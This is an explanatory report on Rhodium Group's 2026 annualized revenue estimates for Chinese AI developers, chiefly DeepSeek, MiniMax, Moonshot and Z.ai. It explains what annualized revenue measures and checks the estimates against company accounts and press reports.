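# Rhodium Group's 2026 annualized revenue estimates for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai

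## What Rhodium published and what annualized revenue measures

Rhodium Group is an American research firm that studies China's economy and policy for governments, companies and institutional investors. In September 2026 it estimated the annualized revenue of China's main AI model businesses at about $10.7 billion. It used a combined $105 billion, roughly ten times as much, for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Annualized revenue is a company's latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. Much of the confusion about these numbers comes from mistaking it for something else.

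Four of the Chinese companies in the estimate, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, are young firms that mainly develop AI models. The two with the largest figures are ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group. Both have many businesses besides AI.

### A report about financing

The estimates come from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright. Its web page is dated 17 September 2026, but the PDF's file name gives 10 September, so Tian and Wright probably finished the text a week before its release.

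Revenue is a secondary topic in Rhodium's publication. Tian and Wright mainly wanted to know how Chinese AI firms pay for their expansion, how long those sources of money can last, and how this financing differs from that of American firms. They thought the question had been neglected because most debate about China's AI industry concerns advanced chips and the US export controls on them. Wright told The New York Times in November that financing constraints would probably be more decisive in the long run. Stan (2026) reported the remark in *China's AI financing gap*, an article for the technology site The Next Web.

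Rhodium surveyed thirteen companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, three telecom operators, four independent data center owners, and the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax. It expects their spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). Their older businesses no longer produce enough cash to pay for this. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The rest has to come mostly from shareholders and banks, because Chinese companies have not yet turned to the bond market as their American counterparts have. Revenue matters because customers' payments are the one source of money that does not depend on investors' confidence. Tian and Wright found Chinese AI revenue so far behind American levels that they expect further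 expansion to depend on the stock market.

Stan also reports Rhodium's finding that AI revenue covers less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending. This matches the headline figures, since $10.7 billion is 7.7% of $139 billion, but the ratio is rough. The spending total includes Huawei, the telecom operators and the data center owners, while the revenue total leaves them out. The ratio also compares revenue annualized from single months with a full year of spending. Correcting for these differences would change the percentage, but revenue would still be far below spending.

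### The four developers

DeepSeek began in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder Liang Wenfeng. It became known for models that rival American ones but use less computing power, and by September 2026 it was preparing for a possible listing in Shanghai, according to China Money Network, a news service that covers Chinese investment.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. When it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its rival Z.ai fell 40% in two days (Fortune, 2026).

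Z.ai, also in Beijing, was called Zhipu AI until recently, and some press accounts still use that name. It develops the GLM models, which have a reputation for coding, and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

MiniMax is based in Shanghai and is also listed in Hong Kong. Besides language models, it sells a video generator, Hailuo, and runs Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters.

Z.ai and MiniMax are listed and have to publish accounts, which helps readers check Rhodium's figures for them. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not have to publish accounts, and neither was in Rhodium's survey of thirteen companies.

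### What customers pay for

Much of this revenue comes from model-as-a-service (MaaS), in which a developer runs a model on its own servers and customers' software uses it over the internet through an interface called an API. The bill usually depends on the number of tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.

Two developers can process the same volume of text and earn very different revenue because their prices differ. Forkast reported that in mid-2026 a million input tokens cost $0.14 on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5.00 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At those prices, a customer sending a billion input tokens a month would pay DeepSeek $140 and OpenAI $5,000.

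A developer's revenue can also be a poor measure of how much its models are used because many Chinese models are open-weight. The developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. Other companies can sell access to it and keep the money. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models are closed, so customers pay for access through a subscription or an API.

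### A month multiplied by twelve

Suppose a company sells API access to a model. It bills $2 million in January, $2 million in February, $3 million in March, $4 million in April, $5 million in May, $6 million in June, $8 million in July and $10 million in August. Its annualized revenue in August is twelve times $10 million, or $120 million.

Its recognized revenue, the amount it reports in its accounts for a period that has ended, is much smaller: $22 million for the first half of the year and $40 million for the eight months to August. If sales stay at $10 million a month until December, the company will recognize $80 million for the year. These numbers are all correct, but they differ because the company has been growing, and faster growth widens the gap. If sales were flat, annualized revenue would equal a year's recognized revenue.

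Z.ai is an extreme case. Fortune put its revenue for all of 2025 at $106 million. Its annualized revenue in August 2026 was about $1.6 billion, fifteen times as much. Both figures can be correct, but the second counts only model-as-a-service revenue. *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), an analysis of the Rhodium report on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains this limit. On the same measure, Z.ai's annualized revenue was just $74 million in January.

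The usual abbreviation, ARR, stands for "annual recurring revenue" and comes from companies that sell software by subscription. If customers have signed for a year, one month's revenue is a fair guide to the next eleven. Customers who pay by the token usually haven't committed to future purchases and can stop at any time. If only $3 million of the imaginary company's August revenue came from annual contracts, its contracted recurring revenue would be $36 million a year, and the other $84 million in its ARR would depend on customers continuing to buy at the August rate.

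ARR is not a forecast either, because it includes no estimate of future growth or decline. By contrast, *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше*, an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua, reports that Z.ai forecasts $3 billion by the end of 2026, up from the $2.4 billion it forecast earlier.

Annualized revenue also depends on the period it is calculated from. A month is standard, but companies and analysts sometimes scale up a single week. Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026), published two weeks before the Rhodium report, puts Z.ai's annualized revenue at $1.6 billion based on August and $2 billion based on the latest week. It also puts MiniMax's at just over $800 million, based on one week. Using a shorter period produces a higher figure for a company that is growing quickly, and it can also project a temporary rise after a product launch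 across a full year.

### The figures

Rhodium's public summary covers spending and financing, so the company figures below come from press reports of the study. Most of those reports draw on a 17 September article by CNBC, the American business broadcaster. Finance.ua has the fullest version of CNBC's list. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) gives the figures for the American companies and the two largest Chinese figures. iFeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a post on a Chinese news portal, gives the months for several of the figures.

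| Company | Annualized revenue | Month | Press account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | July 2026 | iFeng |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | August 2026 | iFeng |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion or $1.8 billion | August 2026 for the lower figure | iFeng (lower), Finance.ua (higher) |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | not given | Finance.ua |
| MiniMax | $800 million | August 2026, going by Huxiu | Finance.ua |
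| DeepSeek | $500 million | not given | Finance.ua |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | not given | International Business Times |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | not given | International Business Times |

Z.ai has two figures because the lower one is Rhodium's for August and the higher one is what the company told investors.

The estimates for the six Chinese companies in the table add up to $10.3 billion with the lower figure for Z.ai, or $10.5 billion with the higher one, which is less than the $10.7 billion total. The missing company is Kuaishou, which runs a short-video platform and sells an AI video generator called Kling. iFeng lists it among the seven developers in the total, but the reports based on CNBC's leave it out.

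Subtraction gives Kuaishou either $400 million or $200 million. Its Kling business brought in more than 850 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). Four such quarters would make about $500 million. That is closer to $400 million, so Rhodium probably used $1.6 billion for Z.ai when it added up the total. The inference is not strong, because ByteDance's figure is "about" $4 billion, and rounding in that number alone could account for the $200 million difference.

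ByteDance and Alibaba account for $6.4 billion of the total, or three-fifths. The four specialist developers together account for $3.9 billion, using the lower figure for Z.ai. That is less than 4% of the revenue Rhodium used for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the familiar "one-tenth" figure also includes ByteDance and Alibaba.

Rhodium's $10.7 billion total combines Chinese figures from different months, which run from March to August 2026, according to iFeng. The figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax are from July or August, so the oldest must belong to Moonshot, DeepSeek or Kuaishou. The earlier of the two Huxiu articles reports that the annualized revenue of China's main model companies rose from about $6 billion in March to nearly $13 billion by the end of August. That tally may not cover the same businesses as Rhodium's, so the gap between the two totals is weak evidence by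 itself. But with growth this fast, any figure from the spring is likely to be well below what the same company was earning by August. For this reason alone, $10.7 billion is more likely to be too low for August than too high.

### Errors in the copies

Other outlets picked up CNBC's story within hours, some of them secondhand. International Business Times worked from CNBC, China Money Network summarized International Business Times, and Finance.ua drew on another Ukrainian site. More coverage followed in November, after The New York Times wrote about the report. For the most part, the outlets reported the $10.7 billion and the American figures accurately, but they were less accurate about what those figures measure.

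The least reliable version is Sputnik's *消费者新闻与商业频道：美国人工智能公司的收入是中国竞争对手的数十倍* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency. It presents the figures as the companies' 2025 revenue, which is badly wrong for Z.ai, whose actual revenue that year was about $100 million. Sputnik also gives Z.ai $1 billion, which matches neither of the figures reported elsewhere. That is the estimate for Moonshot, which is missing from Sputnik's list, so the number was probably attached to the wrong company. The headline puts American firms' revenue at "dozens of times" that of their Chinese rivals, although the article gives the correct ratio of about ten to one.

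Finance.ua reports the numbers correctly but calls ARR "projected annual revenue", although ARR is a shorter period's revenue multiplied up to a full year, not a forecast. Its headline refers to all Chinese AI companies, and Stan writes of "all of China's AI models", but the total covers only seven firms. It excludes Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, a food-delivery company that has trained its own large model. The word "all" may come from Rhodium, because Sputnik quotes a sentence about "all" Chinese models and attributes it to the study.

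In November, EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* reported a figure of $11 billion for six Chinese firms. That estimate is separate from Rhodium's, not a rounded or updated version of it.

According to CNBC's account, as relayed by Finance.ua, only Z.ai's figure came from the company, which had given it to investors. The figures for Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek were Rhodium's estimates, so China Money Network was wrong to write that those companies had "reported" their annualized revenue. Moonshot declined to comment, dismissing the estimates as market rumor and speculation, and DeepSeek did not reply.

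## Z.ai and MiniMax: estimates that company accounts can test

Z.ai and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have since published results for 2025 and the first half of 2026. Rhodium's annualized revenue estimates, $1.6 billion for Z.ai and $800 million for MiniMax, are for August. Between the end of June and August, Z.ai's annualized revenue tripled and MiniMax's probably more than doubled. Readers can therefore use the accounts to check how fast the companies grew up to June, but not to directly confirm the August estimates.

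Both figures match numbers the companies had already disclosed. MiniMax's founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, told investors on 26 August that the company's August ARR had passed $800 million, as Liu (2026) reported in *MiniMax8月年度经常性收入超53亿元* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. CNBC, however, described MiniMax's figure as Rhodium's own estimate. Z.ai reported its $1.6 billion figure on 31 August with its interim results. Rhodium probably took both numbers from the companies, so the match does not independently confirm them.

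### Z.ai's move from installations to the cloud

Until 2026 Z.ai earned most of its money by selling models to banks, state-owned companies and government agencies, adapting each model and installing it on the customer's own servers. In *China’s Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom* (2026), Mo and Chen put this revenue at 533.9 million yuan ($77.3 million) for 2025, or 73.7% of the company's total.

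The rest came from model-as-a-service, which Z.ai's accounts call "open platform and API". This category also includes coding services, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. The best known is the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers that Z.ai launched in 2025. It had attracted more than 242,000 paying developers by the 2025 annual results, which Z.ai published under the name Knowledge Atlas.

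The proportions reversed in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives total revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million). Cloud and API sales made up 825 million yuan ($123 million), or 86.5%, and installations made up the other 13.5%.

Installation's share of revenue fell from 73.7% to 13.5% mainly because cloud revenue grew. Installation revenue was 129 million yuan in the first half of 2026, a fifth less than a year earlier, but its share would have dropped to about 16% even if that revenue had not fallen. Cloud revenue grew more than fivefold in each half-year, from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to about 161 million in the second half and 825 million in the first half of 2026.

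Z.ai says its early models could not finish a task alone. Customers had to fit them into their own systems, so they bought one-time licenses and projects. Once the models could write and repair whole programs, customers began to pay for continuous use. Zhang (2026), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes Z.ai on another reason for the change, which is that the costs of delivering and maintaining installations are fairly fixed, limiting the gains from scale.

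It is less clear how deliberate the change was. In its interim announcement, the company said it had "proactively scaled back" its licensing business, but its board secretary, Xiao Lei, told analysts that management had not designed the new revenue mix, which was a natural result of better models. The financial accounts fit Xiao's explanation better, since growth in cloud sales explains nearly all of the shift.

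The older business also complicates any ARR for the whole company. A customer who buys a license may not buy another next month, so multiplying a month of such sales by twelve makes little sense. Z.ai's published ARR through August covered only model-as-a-service. China AI Map's *Revenue & ARR* (2026), an online tracker, estimated company-wide ARR at $300 million to $500 million when the model-as-a-service figure was $250 million. The upper half of that range looks too high, because adding all of 2025's installation revenue to $250 million gives only about $327 million.

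### From $74 million to $1.6 billion

Z.ai's growth path comes from several disclosures, some of them made months after the date they describe.

| Date in 2026 | Z.ai's ARR | Implied monthly revenue | When and by whom published |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $74 million | $6 million | September, by Rhodium |
| March | $250 million | $21 million | 31 March, by Z.ai |
| End of June | $530–540 million | $45 million | 31 August, by Z.ai |
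| Early July | $1 billion | $83 million | July, by Z.ai |
| End of August | $1.6 billion | $133 million | 31 August, by Z.ai |
| First half of September | $1.8 billion | $150 million | 16 September, by Z.ai |

KrASIA's *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR* (2026), published in July, gives some support to Rhodium's January estimate of $74 million. It reports that Z.ai's annualized revenue grew fifteen times in six months to reach $1 billion, which implies about $67 million in January. An investor quoted in the article had not expected Z.ai to reach $1 billion to $1.5 billion until the end of the year.

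Most of the later figures come from Xiao's call with analysts on 31 August, which Wallstreetcn's *智谱电话会* (2026) covers in detail. Xiao counted three official disclosures, in March, July and August, then gave the end-of-June figure, which Z.ai had not released before.

The interim accounts provide a check on the first half of this path. If cloud revenue was $6 million in January, $21 million in March and $45 million in June, and grew steadily in between, it would total about $145 million for the six months. Z.ai recognized $123 million, 15% less, which is close enough to make the ARR figures up to June believable.

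The shortfall probably has two causes. ARR at the end of a month is higher than that month's annualized revenue if sales rose during the month. Xiao also told analysts that Z.ai's ARR measures orders as management counts them, and that the accounts spread revenue differently. If a programmer pays $120 in March for a year's subscription, the accounts recognize about $10 a month, while a measure of orders may count more of the money at once. Press reports of the call do not give Z.ai's formula, so outsiders cannot convert one measure into the other exactly.

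The accounts offer no such check on July and August, when Z.ai added two-thirds of its $1.6 billion. ARR was about $535 million at the end of June, and Securities Times's *智谱，约50亿美元融资落定* (2026) dates the $1 billion figure to early July. If both dates are right, ARR nearly doubled within days. Z.ai didn't yet have a full month of July revenue, so it must have annualized revenue from a shorter or rolling period.

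Xiao said the growth came in pulses and blamed mismatches between demand and computing power. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) describes the most important mismatch. Demand rose so sharply after Z.ai released its GLM-5 model in February that the company ran short of computing power and suspended sales of the Coding Plan. For part of this time it admitted 500 new subscribers a day. After adding capacity, it fully reopened sales in late July and early August, and sales rose more than fifteenfold.

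This makes August a poor month to multiply by twelve. Some of its sales came from people who had waited months to subscribe, and that backlog can only be cleared once. If the new subscribers stay, so will the higher revenue, but August's figures cannot show how many will renew.

Z.ai also depends heavily on a few customers. Xiao told analysts that the ten largest by revenue used more than 15 trillion of the roughly 40 trillion tokens the platform processed each day. Their share of revenue may differ, but losing one or two of them could noticeably reduce ARR.

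Usage figures are a poor substitute for Z.ai's revenue. By the end of August, the company was processing over 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, and its average API price had roughly doubled. If both changes applied to everything it sold, revenue would have risen about eightyfold. ARR rose only 22-fold, so Z.ai earned about half as much per token as in January. This is probably partly because Coding Plan subscribers don't pay per token. Another likely reason is GLM-5.3-Flash, which costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.2 and processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days of testing in August.

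### Where the $1.8 billion comes from

Z.ai gave the higher figure, $1.8 billion, in a call with analysts and investors on 16 September. According to Wallstreetcn's *智谱分析师交流会* (2026), it was for the first half of September and covered all of the company's businesses. Tian and Wright had probably finished their text about a week earlier, which would explain why Rhodium used the August figure.

The two numbers therefore differ in both date and coverage, and either difference could be large enough to explain the gap.

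The date matters because Z.ai's ARR grew so quickly, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. That is a 21.6-fold increase in seven months, or an average of 55% a month, compounded. At that rate, ARR would rise 12.5%, from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion, in about eight days.

The average overstates how fast Z.ai was growing by late summer. Its ARR rose 60% between early July and the end of August. At that slower pace, it would have reached $1.8 billion about two weeks later, which still fits a figure for the first half of September. The date is a possible explanation, but the arithmetic does not prove it.

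It is harder to judge whether the two figures cover the same revenue. Installations brought in about $19 million in the first half of the year, or $38 million annualized, which is less than a fifth of the $200 million difference. But Z.ai had also begun selling CoWork, a service in which AI agents carry out complex tasks within a company's operations. CoWork orders passed 1 billion yuan ($149 million) within a month of the release of GLM-5.3 in August. If these were one-year contracts that the August figure had left out, they would add about $187 million together with the installations. Reports on the call give neither the length of the contracts nor a breakdown of the $1.8 billion.

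Z.ai's $1.6 billion figure is model-as-a-service ARR for the end of August, while the $1.8 billion figure is company-wide ARR for early September. Part of the increase may come from counting more businesses, so the two figures don't show how much Z.ai's revenue grew in those two weeks.

Huxiu's $2 billion figure, based on a single week, appeared about two weeks before this call. The later, broader figure of $1.8 billion is lower, which suggests that week was unusually good.

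On the same call, Z.ai also raised its year-end forecast to $3 billion. The earlier forecast of $2.4 billion had been cautious. Xiao described it as linear, which fits the figures, since Z.ai reached $1.6 billion in eight months, or $200 million a month, and four more months at that rate would bring it to $2.4 billion. Reaching $3 billion by December would take growth of about 17% a month. If Z.ai had kept growing at 55% a month, it would end the year above $9 billion, so even management expected growth to slow sharply.

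### MiniMax's $800 million

According to Huxiu, MiniMax recognized $116.6 million of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $19 million a month. An ARR of $800 million implies $67 million a month, about three and a half times as much. The question is whether growth can explain the difference.

Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026) reports that MiniMax's revenue was 81.8% higher in the second quarter than in the first. That implies about $41 million in the first quarter and $75 million in the second. Steady growth of 22% a month would produce these totals, with revenue of about $14 million in February and $30 million in June.

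The February estimate is about $163 million annualized. China AI Map listed MiniMax's ARR as above $150 million in early March, so the accounts agree well with the company's earlier ARR.

Huxiu also cites Rhodium's finding that MiniMax's ARR grew about fourfold or fivefold from February to August, depending on how the Chinese phrase is read. "About fivefold" is probably the better translation. Read strictly, the phrase means an increase of four times the original amount, which makes the August figure five times February's. Fivefold growth to $800 million implies an ARR of $160 million in February, almost exactly what the accounts suggest. Fourfold growth implies $200 million, or about $17 million a month, which is rather high for a quarter in which MiniMax averaged less than $14 million a month.

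With that correction, the reported growth accounts for the difference between the first-half average and August only if it sped up after June. At 22% a month, revenue would have reached about $45 million in August, for an ARR of $540 million. To reach $67 million, revenue had to grow by almost half in both July and August.

That is fast but possible. MiniMax released its M3 language model in June at the same price as the weaker M2 series. In early August it published H3, a visual generation model, and use of its own paid H3 service grew quickly. Z.ai's growth shows that a developer's ARR can triple in two months, although the reopening of the Coding Plan was a special circumstance.

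A larger concern is that the figure may be based on only one week of revenue. Yan announced August's ARR on the 26th, before the month ended, and the earlier Huxiu article describes it as one week's revenue scaled up. If so, MiniMax earned a little over $15 million that week, and outsiders can't tell whether the rest of August was as good. H3 had been out for only about three weeks, so the chosen week may have included a burst of early interest.

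### Companion apps and enterprise customers

Z.ai used to depend on installations, while MiniMax relied on consumers. In the first half of 2025, MiniMax got only 30.3% of its revenue from business customers and the rest from consumer products such as Talkie and Hailuo.

Zhang reports that these apps averaged about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only 1.77 million people, or roughly 6%, paid. MiniMax also sells advertising on Talkie, which brought in 20.9% of the company's revenue in the same period. Advertising income depends on how many people use the app and what advertisers will pay, so it can change even if API sales don't.

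By the first half of 2026, the open platform and other enterprise services had overtaken consumer products in revenue. They brought in $73.9 million, eight times as much as a year earlier, and made up 63.4% of the total. Consumer products brought in the remaining $43 million or so, about twice as much as a year earlier.

MiniMax said that about 80% of its August ARR came from business customers and 20% from consumers. Comparing this split with the first-half accounts shows where the extra revenue would have to come from.

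| MiniMax revenue | Monthly average, first half of 2026 | Monthly rate implied by August ARR |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise services and API | $12 million | $53 million |
| Consumer apps | $7 million | $13 million |
| Total | $19 million | $67 million |

Nearly nine-tenths of the increase comes from companies and developers, so the $800 million depends mainly on whether they keep using MiniMax's models as heavily as they did in August. MiniMax expects them to use more, because software agents turn one human request into many calls to a model. The company processed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. Agents can also make revenue less steady, since a developer who finds a cheaper model may be able to switch all of this traffic to it at once.

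About 60% of MiniMax's first-half revenue came from outside China, so the company depends less on Chinese customers than its nationality might suggest. That figure combines consumer and business revenue, however, and does not show where the new API customers are.

### What the 2026 accounts will be able to settle

Recognized revenue offers more assurance than ARR because auditors check the annual accounts. Z.ai's 2026 half-year figures are unaudited, but they follow the same accounting rules and will form part of the audited full-year results. For ARR, management chooses the period, which businesses to include and how to count orders. Between August and September, Z.ai changed at least which businesses it included.

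Accounts are published late and can't show whether customers will return. ARR is more current, and for both companies it agrees reasonably well with the accounts for the months that can be compared. The first-half accounts therefore give no sign that either company was inventing revenue, but they don't show whether August was typical.

In October, Zhang reported estimates from the research group Epoch AI of about $1.8 billion for Z.ai and about $800 million for MiniMax, which repeat the companies' September and August numbers. Z.ai also has a new source of income in the last quarter of the year, because cloud companies began sharing revenue from its models in October. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for using AI models, that month.

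The 2026 results will provide a better test. Z.ai published its 2025 results on 31 March, so its 2026 results should appear in spring 2027. The ARR figures, if sound, imply roughly what those results should contain.

If MiniMax's revenue was about $45 million in July and $67 million a month from August to December, its total for the year, including the first half, would be about $500 million. A total well below that would mean that the August figure was based on an unusually strong week or that sales fell afterward.

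If Z.ai's cloud revenue was $83 million in July and $133 million in each month from August to December, its cloud revenue for the year would be about $870 million. If monthly revenue instead rose in equal steps to an ARR of $3 billion in December, the total would be about $1.2 billion. Recognized revenue could be somewhat lower in both cases because Z.ai's ARR counts orders. Z.ai could therefore meet its $3 billion ARR forecast and still report $1.2 billion of revenue for 2026.

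## Moonshot and DeepSeek: estimates that rest on press reports and investor material

Rhodium put Moonshot's annualized revenue at about $1 billion and DeepSeek's at about $500 million. Neither company had published accounts at the time, and most of what outsiders know about their sales comes from people close to their funding rounds who gave numbers to journalists. The Moonshot estimate probably comes from what the company told investors, since it matches the figure it reportedly gave them for August 2026. The DeepSeek estimate probably comes from a mid-July press report.

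### Moonshot's path to $1 billion

Moonshot earns money from monthly subscriptions to its Kimi apps and from API access for developers and companies. Sales rose sharply in early 2026, after it released the Kimi K2.5 model. Trivium China's *Chinese AI labs see fast growth, still far behind US* (2026), an April briefing, mentions a report that Moonshot earned more in February than in all of 2025.

That report is better evidence of a turning point in Moonshot's revenue than of the amount. Moonshot's ARR reached $100 million only in March, or about $8 million a month. If February was no better than March, the report implies that Moonshot earned less than about $8 million in all of 2025, compared with MiniMax's $79 million. Either Moonshot had very little revenue in 2025 or the report compared something narrower than total sales.

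Two Chinese newspapers published dated ARR figures on 30 June in their coverage of Moonshot's fundraising. Shanghai Securities News reported that ARR had passed $100 million in March, $200 million in May and $300 million by mid-June (relayed in TMTPost's *ARR破3亿美元，月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*). STAR Market Daily attributed the $300 million figure to someone at an institution close to Moonshot, who said the company had disclosed it in talks about a new funding round (in TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*).

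Bloomberg dates the $200 million to April instead of May. Its July report, republished as *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), also gives $300 million for June, citing people familiar with a private deal. Moonshot released K2.6 and K2.7 Code between K2.5 and K3. The June reports attribute the growth to better models and heavier use by developers, but do not match each milestone to a release.

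Kimi K3 came out on 17 July with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open-weight model at the time. Demand nearly overwhelmed Moonshot's servers. The company stopped accepting new subscribers on the evening of 19 July, according to TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. Huxiu's *月之暗面，为什么需要一场闪电式IPO？* (2026) explains that Moonshot reserved its limited computing power for business customers, whose fees cover the cost of serving them. A heavy user of the Kimi app can cost more to serve than the 59 yuan ($9) monthly fee.

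The $1 billion figure followed in September. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (Yang Liang, 2026) summarized a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had recently told investors its ARR passed $1 billion in August. Bloomberg's sources credited K3 and said that interest in both Kimi subscriptions and the models Moonshot hosts was still growing.

| Month in 2026 | Moonshot's ARR | Implied monthly revenue | How the figure became public |
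|---|---|---|---|
| March | over $100 million | $8 million | Shanghai Securities News, 30 June |
| April or May | over $200 million | $17 million | Bloomberg (April), Shanghai Securities News (May) |
| Mid-June | over $300 million | $25 million | Funding talks, in the press on 30 June |
| August | over $1 billion | $83 million | Investor briefing, in the press by 12 September |

The last step requires much faster growth than the earlier ones. ARR tripled in the three months to mid-June, or about 44% a month, but then had to grow by at least 60% a month to pass $1 billion by the end of August.

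K3 could have done this by attracting more use and by raising the price of each token. Huxiu puts K3's API price at 100 yuan ($15) per million tokens, two or three times what Chinese rivals charged. In June, API sales made up more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue, or at least $210 million of the $300 million annualized. If subscriptions had stayed flat while Moonshot turned new customers away, API revenue would have had to more than quadruple, to about $910 million. However, the pause did not last the whole summer. CFi.cn's *月之暗面K3发布ARR暴增至3亿美元 商业化加速兑现* (2026), which summarizes an analyst's note from mid-August, refers to it in the past tense and says that Moonshot recorded its largest one-day rise in ARR after the launch.

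The meaning of the 70% figure changed as other outlets repeated it. STAR Market Daily gave it as the API share of all Kimi revenue, Huxiu as the share of business customers, and CFi.cn as the API share of revenue from only business customers. STAR Market Daily's version is closest to the funding talks and is the safest to use.

It is not certain where Rhodium got its own figure. Tian and Wright probably finished their text around 10 September, two days before Bloomberg's report reached Chinese news sites. They may have heard the number from an investor before Bloomberg published it, or added it in the last days before release. Either way, the figure must describe August, because Moonshot's ARR was only $300 million in June. Moonshot dismissed Rhodium's estimates as market rumor, but that is hard to read as a denial because the company had reportedly given investors the same number.

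Moonshot wants to reach $2 billion by the end of the year. That would take growth of about 19% a month from August, far slower than its growth over the summer. The $1 billion probably includes little or no money from other companies that host K3, since Moonshot was still negotiating a share of that revenue in late August.

### DeepSeek's $500 million

The Information published the earliest known version of DeepSeek's figure in July. Three people with knowledge of the matter said the company's annualized revenue had recently reached $400 million to $500 million, thanks to API sales. The same article reported a new funding round of 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and plans for a stock market listing. Zhang's *DeepSeek开始筹备上市，年度经常性收入达4亿至5亿美元* dates the news to 15 July.

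Rhodium probably used the middle of this range. According to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), Rhodium calculated that DeepSeek's valuation was 163 times its ARR. Zhang puts the valuation in the July talks at about $74 billion, and dividing that by 163 gives an ARR of $454 million. An ARR of $500 million would give a multiple of 148. The "$500 million" in the press is therefore probably $450 million rounded up, from a report that was two months old when Rhodium published.

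This also helps date the other figures in Rhodium's total, the oldest of which is from March. Moonshot's figure is from August and DeepSeek's is most likely from June or July, so the March figure is probably Kuaishou's.

### The jump to $1 billion in September

On 24 September, a week after Rhodium's report, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported a figure twice Rhodium's, citing two people with direct knowledge. Zhang's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* adds that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given the number at a recent investor meeting held under strict confidentiality terms.

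In October, Epoch AI used a figure of about $1 billion for DeepSeek, in estimates that Zhang describes as current to September. The only known source of that figure is the leak from Liang's meeting, so Epoch probably relied on it too. Rhodium could not have, because its report came out before the leak.

The later date explains why the two research groups used different figures. The Information reported the $1 billion as a rise from less than $500 million a few months earlier.

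A difference in scope explains very little. The July figure covered only API sales, but these make up almost all of DeepSeek's revenue, according to Zhang's account of the September meeting.

The price rise could account for the entire increase in ARR. In August DeepSeek raised its API prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level, depending on the model. If usage had stayed the same, even the smallest of these rises would have taken ARR from $450 million to just over $1 billion.

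Larger price rises on some models should have raised it further. Liang told investors that the company had not lost customers, but those customers may have bought fewer tokens or switched to cheaper models. DeepSeek released a cheaper model, V4.1-Flash, in September. It had also begun charging more at peak hours, which gave customers a reason to move work to other hours. The reports do not give token volumes for July and September, so it is impossible to separate the effect of prices from that of usage.

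A Wallstreetcn headline also casts doubt on how DeepSeek's ARR was calculated. The headline, dated 26 August and listed beside Zhang's September article, puts DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan, ten times as much as a year earlier. That is about $71 million, or an average of $10 million a month, whereas an ARR of $400 million to $500 million requires $33 million to $42 million a month.

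Fast growth alone does not easily explain this gap. The July story appeared mid-month, so it must have described June or early July. If DeepSeek earned $33 million in June and again in July, that leaves only about $4 million for January to May, or less than $1 million a month. But the company averaged about $1 million a month in the first seven months of 2025, so its sales would have had to stay flat for a year and then rise more than thirtyfold.

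More likely, someone annualized an unusually busy week or two, or counted customer prepayments that DeepSeek had not yet recognized as revenue. The seven-month figure could also be wrong, since it too comes from a press report. Rhodium cites an API gross margin of about 83%, which appears in the same Wallstreetcn headline, so Tian and Wright may well have known about the lower revenue. They were comparing companies by ARR, and seven months of sales would not have been comparable.

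The evidence best supports annualized revenue of $400 million to $500 million around early July and about $1 billion in September. Both figures come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Rhodium's figure was out of date when it appeared, but that does not mean it was too low for July. If the seven-month revenue is right, Rhodium's figure was probably too high for that month.

### Why a famous company earns so little

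DeepSeek's chatbot has about 130 million monthly users in China, according to figures from the data firm QuestMobile that Zhang quotes. It is free and carries no advertising, so it earns no revenue.

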